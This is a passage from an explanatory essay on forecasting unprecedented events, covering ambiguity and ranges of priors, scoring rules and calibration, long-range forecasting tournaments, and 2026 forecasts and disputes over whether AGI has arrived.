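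Epstein and Schneider ask whether this preference should last. If the unknown urn never changes, repeated draws reveal its contents and the preference should fade. In their other example, a new administrator replaces most of the balls before each draw, so the preference can reasonably last forever. Their model therefore allows both a set of priors over what stays fixed and a set of likelihoods for influences that change in ways the forecaster doesn't try to learn.

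In this model, more evidence can make her less certain. Epstein and Schneider calculate her range of probabilities for the colour of the permanent ball when three in every five draws are black. If she keeps every theory that explains the draws at least a thousandth as well as the best one, her range is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer record allows more elaborate explanations. For example, all the black draws might have come from urns where almost every replaceable ball was white, which would be strong evidence that the permanent ball is black.

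To choose between options, she calculates each option's lowest expected value across her set of probabilities and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. The company described earlier can spend $1 million to save $20 million if an unprecedented event happens within ten years. Suppose its range for the event's probability is 0 to 23.3%, as in the table. If it declines, its expected loss could be as high as $4.7 million, so it spends the $1 million. A second company has nothing to lose from the event but can invest $1 million to receive $20 million if the event happens. Its worst case is a probability of 0, which would mean losing the $1 million, so it declines.

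The companies have the same range and face the same odds, but the first acts as if the event were fairly likely and the second as if it were very unlikely. If both had used the same single probability, and neither minded risk, they would have made the same choice. At the 12.3% from Laplace's rule, both would have spent the money.

A company could instead change course only if every probability in its range favours doing so. Grant and colleagues connect this unanimity rule with their own model. Under this rule, neither company would spend anything, because the money is wasted if the chance is below 5%. A company with a range therefore also needs a decision rule, which can matter as much as the range.

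### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can repeat the betting argument here, since each company's decision still implies a bound on the probability it assigns. On this view, the range only allowed that probability to vary with the question being asked.

Worst-case reasoning can also lead people to miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone has learned that the permanent ball in the changing urns is black. The chance of drawing black is then between 40% and 80%, and the chance of drawing white is between 20% and 60%. Using the worst case for each, she values a ticket that pays $100 on black at $40 and one that pays $100 on white at $20. If a seller offers her the black ticket for $45 and later the white one for $45, she refuses both, even though buying both would have guaranteed her a $10 profit. She could avoid this by considering the offers together, but real decisions often come one at a time.

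A Bayesian can express doubt about a prior by putting a further prior over the candidates. Suppose Carla can't decide between Anna's 10% and Ben's 90% for the higher hazard, and gives each equal weight, which is the same as starting at 50%. After 150 quiet years she would be at about 20%, and her chance of a transition in the next 50 years would be 12%, compared with Anna's 6% and Ben's 29%. She can act on this number, but the 12% alone doesn't show that she was undecided between two very different views.

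Bayesians answer that a forecaster's doubt about her probability should show in how readily she revises it. Two people can start with the same probability but different numbers of virtual successes, as in Davidson's formula, so that the same failures lower one estimate much more than the other. The person who expects to learn more also has more reason to pay for research or delay a decision. This is a good answer when useful evidence is coming. If none will arrive before the event, two people with the same probability and the same aims should act alike, even if their reasons for that probability are very different.

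Epstein and Schneider would object that averaging over priors can't produce the choices that Ellsberg described, because it always gives a single number. Many Bayesians regard those choices as mistakes. Bordley is more sympathetic to people who refuse both sides of a bet, since an unforeseen event might change what the winnings are worth. He concludes that the usual argument about sure losses doesn't apply when such events are possible, but he still recommends using a single set of probabilities to make decisions.

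A forecaster can use both a single number and a range. Carla can act on 12% and also report that Anna's prior gives 6% and Ben's gives 29%, so that other people can check whether their decisions would change within that range.

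## How a forecast of a single event can be tested

Nobody can check Carla's 12% chance of a transition directly, because the transition will either happen or it won't. People can check how well she has forecast other events, but they need a way to score those forecasts.

### Scoring rules and calibration

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The two most common rules are the Brier score and the log score. If f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

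Brier score = (f − x)²

log score = −ln f if the event happens, and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event gets a Brier score of 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Both rules are proper, which means she expects the lowest score when she reports what she believes. If she believes 10%, for example, she expects a Brier score of 0.09 if she reports 10% and 0.10 if she reports zero.

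The Brier and log scoring rules differ most on small probabilities. Suppose Anna gave a 1% chance to an event that then happened, and Ben gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of zero would have received an infinite log penalty.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration is only part of forecasting well. Suppose 10 out of 100 possible events happen, and Anna gave each of the 100 a 10% chance. Ben gave 40% to 20 of them, of which eight happened, and 2.5% to the other 80, of which two happened. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Anna's average Brier score is 0.09 and Ben's is 0.0675, which is better because he could partly tell which events would happen.

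Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so testers usually compare forecasters on the same questions.

### How little one outcome shows

Suppose Anna gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 and Ben gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is 2 in Ben's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would then give Ben's a 67% probability if transformative AI had arrived and just under 49% if it hadn't.

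A likelihood ratio of 20 would take her from even odds to about 95%. To get one, she would have to compare Anna and Ben on many questions. Suppose Anna always says 5%, Ben always says 10%, and the events really do happen 10% of the time. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio then grows on average by

0.1 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

per question. Since ln 20 is about 3.0, she needs about 145 independent questions. Even with that many, the ratio would fall short of 20 about half the time, and there would be a 13% chance that the record favoured Anna.

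Real tests are not much bigger than this. Metaculus scored 297 questions in a comparison of human forecasters and AI systems in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the next round, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

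A single outcome can count heavily against an extreme forecast. If Anna had given transformative AI a 0.1% chance and Ben 50%, its arrival would favour Ben's forecast by 500 to 1. But when forecasts are moderate, one outcome can't show which is better. Asking about each year up to 2036 doesn't provide the many questions needed, since the arrival can happen in at most one of those years. The test therefore has to assess the forecaster, or her method, on many other questions.

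### Long-range forecasts of world politics

Few people have recorded precise forecasts and then waited decades for the results. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did so in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, as did 34 people in 1997. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

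Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than the other participants did. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. The specialists' average Brier score was 0.05, compared with 0.08 for the others and 0.10 for a rule that gave every country the true overall frequency, which nobody could have known at the time. On questions about borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15 over 25 years, only slightly better than the 0.17 from the equivalent rule.

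This is evidence of long-range skill, but there is little of it. The 25-year proliferation results contain only three distinct changes, in India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance, and that the period was calm.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is closer to forecasting an event without precedent. The proliferation specialists put it at 11% within 25 years and the others at 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better. But Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average log score of 3.21 and the others 2.63, where lower is better. They add that nobody can know whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5%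 a year, there was a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack.

### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, has run the largest tests that include AI. In 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). They answered 172 questions in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

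The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. AI progressed faster than either group had expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
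| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts. That is far too high, because the four outcomes are not independent.

In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

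Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

Later surveys also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since June 2025. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five,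 and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The result was therefore less surprising than the percentages suggest.

In spring 2026, the panel predicted how long a task an AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress expected for the year had therefore happened by 8 May, though this doesn't yet show that the forecast was wrong.

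### Whether the skill carries over

A good record on such questions doesn't appear to show whom to believe about a transition. The Forecasting Research Institute compared accuracy on the 38 questions with views on the risk of human extinction and other catastrophes by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters therefore don't hold a distinctive view that others could adopt. Similarly, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave 10-year estimates of the risk of nuclear war that were well below everyone else's, but the two groups' 100-year estimates were almost the same, at 40% and 42%.

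The success of the no-change rule is another reason for caution. The rule scores well when most things stay much as they are, but it will always miss a transition. A forecaster could build an excellent record by leaning towards no change in years when little happens, just as the earlier bell curve fitted 150 years of growth.

Tetlock and colleagues describe a reasonable reply from people more hopeful about long-range forecasting, which is that giving a good record no weight would require certainty that some break has made the past useless as a guide. For most questions, such certainty would be absurd. But a transition to transformative AI might be such a break, so how much weight the record deserves depends partly on the event in dispute.

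AI forecasters could ease the shortage of data. In summer 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, many of which concern novel events. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from those. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that developers can repeatedly give a system only the information available at some past date and have it forecast what came next. People can't forget outcomes they already know, so this doesn't work for them.

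Developers could therefore test one method on thousands of past questions, but few of those would resemble the arrival of transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists how fast AI systems' accuracy declines on less conventional questions as an open problem. When the institute tried conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse.

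Forecasters can also choose test questions for their relevance. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to look for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach 20%, so one such question is unlikely to bring the groups into agreement. Its answer would still be more relevant to the models behind their forecasts than the answer to a question about hydrogen prices, which has no bearing on them.

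### The forecasts in 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, but they also describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The arrival date is when most members of the panel agree that such a system exists.

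The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of its Automated Coder, a narrower milestone. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) gives Lifland's as mid-2030. Both medians date from spring 2026, before the group made a small revision.

Metaculus has two questions about general AI. The easier one requires a system that can pass a set of language, mathematics and video game tests. The harder one also requires the system to get through a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify the machine, and to assemble a complicated model car. The medians below come from Metaculus's list of questions on 26 July 2026.

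| Forecaster | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, if the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if the panel agrees that it exists before 2100 | 2050 |

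The forecasts in the last two rows are conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so a median of 2050 means a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Without the condition, the experts' median would be nearer 2057.

The table allows a rough comparison between differences of definition and differences of opinion. Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree by about two years on the same event, and the two LEAP groups disagree by three. The Metaculus crowd's dates for its easier and harder questions are four years apart. We can't tell how much of the 18-year gap between Metaculus's harder question and the LEAP experts comes from the definition, because different people answered the two questions. Neither definition is simply stricter, since Metaculus requires work with a robot and LEAP excludes physical tasks. Each forecast is also very uncertain. The median LEAP expert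 gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it comes before 2100.

Another LEAP question shows how definitions affect forecasts within one group. The panel estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would be at the level that includes agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be at the level above. This puts their chance of something like transformative AI by 2040 at about 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. The two answers are compatible because transformative AI need not be AGI, though part of the gap may arise because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians.

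Forecasters' published ranges are hard to compare. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* uses guessed 80% ranges for several researchers because they reported their uncertainty in different ways.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

People must agree on whether the event has happened before they can score these forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues use a clairvoyance test, under which a question is clear enough if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. Their nuclear proliferation question required an official declaration and a verified test explosion. India was a borderline case, but counting it as a nuclear power ten years earlier left the five-year Brier scores unchanged.

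Many older forecasts fail this test. Open Philanthropy found that imprecise wording often makes it hard to judge whether long-range forecasts were accurate, and that the information needed to check them may no longer be available.

AGI fails it too, as became clear when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* criticises Huang for never defining the term and Marcus for relying on ten requirements from a bet, some of which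 look more like requirements for superintelligence.

Test results didn't settle whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained that score with software features OpenAI had designed, and 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. Dreamina's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (2026) notes that the foundation declines to call Astra AGI. One expert in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, and another thought no definition was stable enough to judge Astra by.

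Suppose Anna had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and Ben had given it 10%. If Astra counts as AGI, the likelihood ratio is 10 in Ben's favour. If it doesn't, and no other system qualifies by then, the ratio is 1.1 in Anna's favour. Anna and Ben could therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whose forecast was better.

A forecasting question can be resolved by the judgment of a chosen person or panel. One question in the 2022 tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% probability and experts 9%. LEAP relies on a majority of its own panel. A forecaster then has to predict people's opinions as well as the technology, and the two are easy to confuse. An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute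 at first presented the answers as probabilities of the scenarios themselves, but someone who expects 30% of a panel to choose a scenario may think the scenario itself very unlikely. The institute revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

Metaculus avoids this by fixing its tests in advance, but a system might pass them all without being what people meant by AGI. Traders in a small market on the site Manifold, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put the chance of that at 76%. Chow and colleagues chose a threshold that leaves much less room for dispute, growth in world output above 30% a year. But a forecast could not be settled until growth passed that threshold, which might happen years after AGI arrived, or never.
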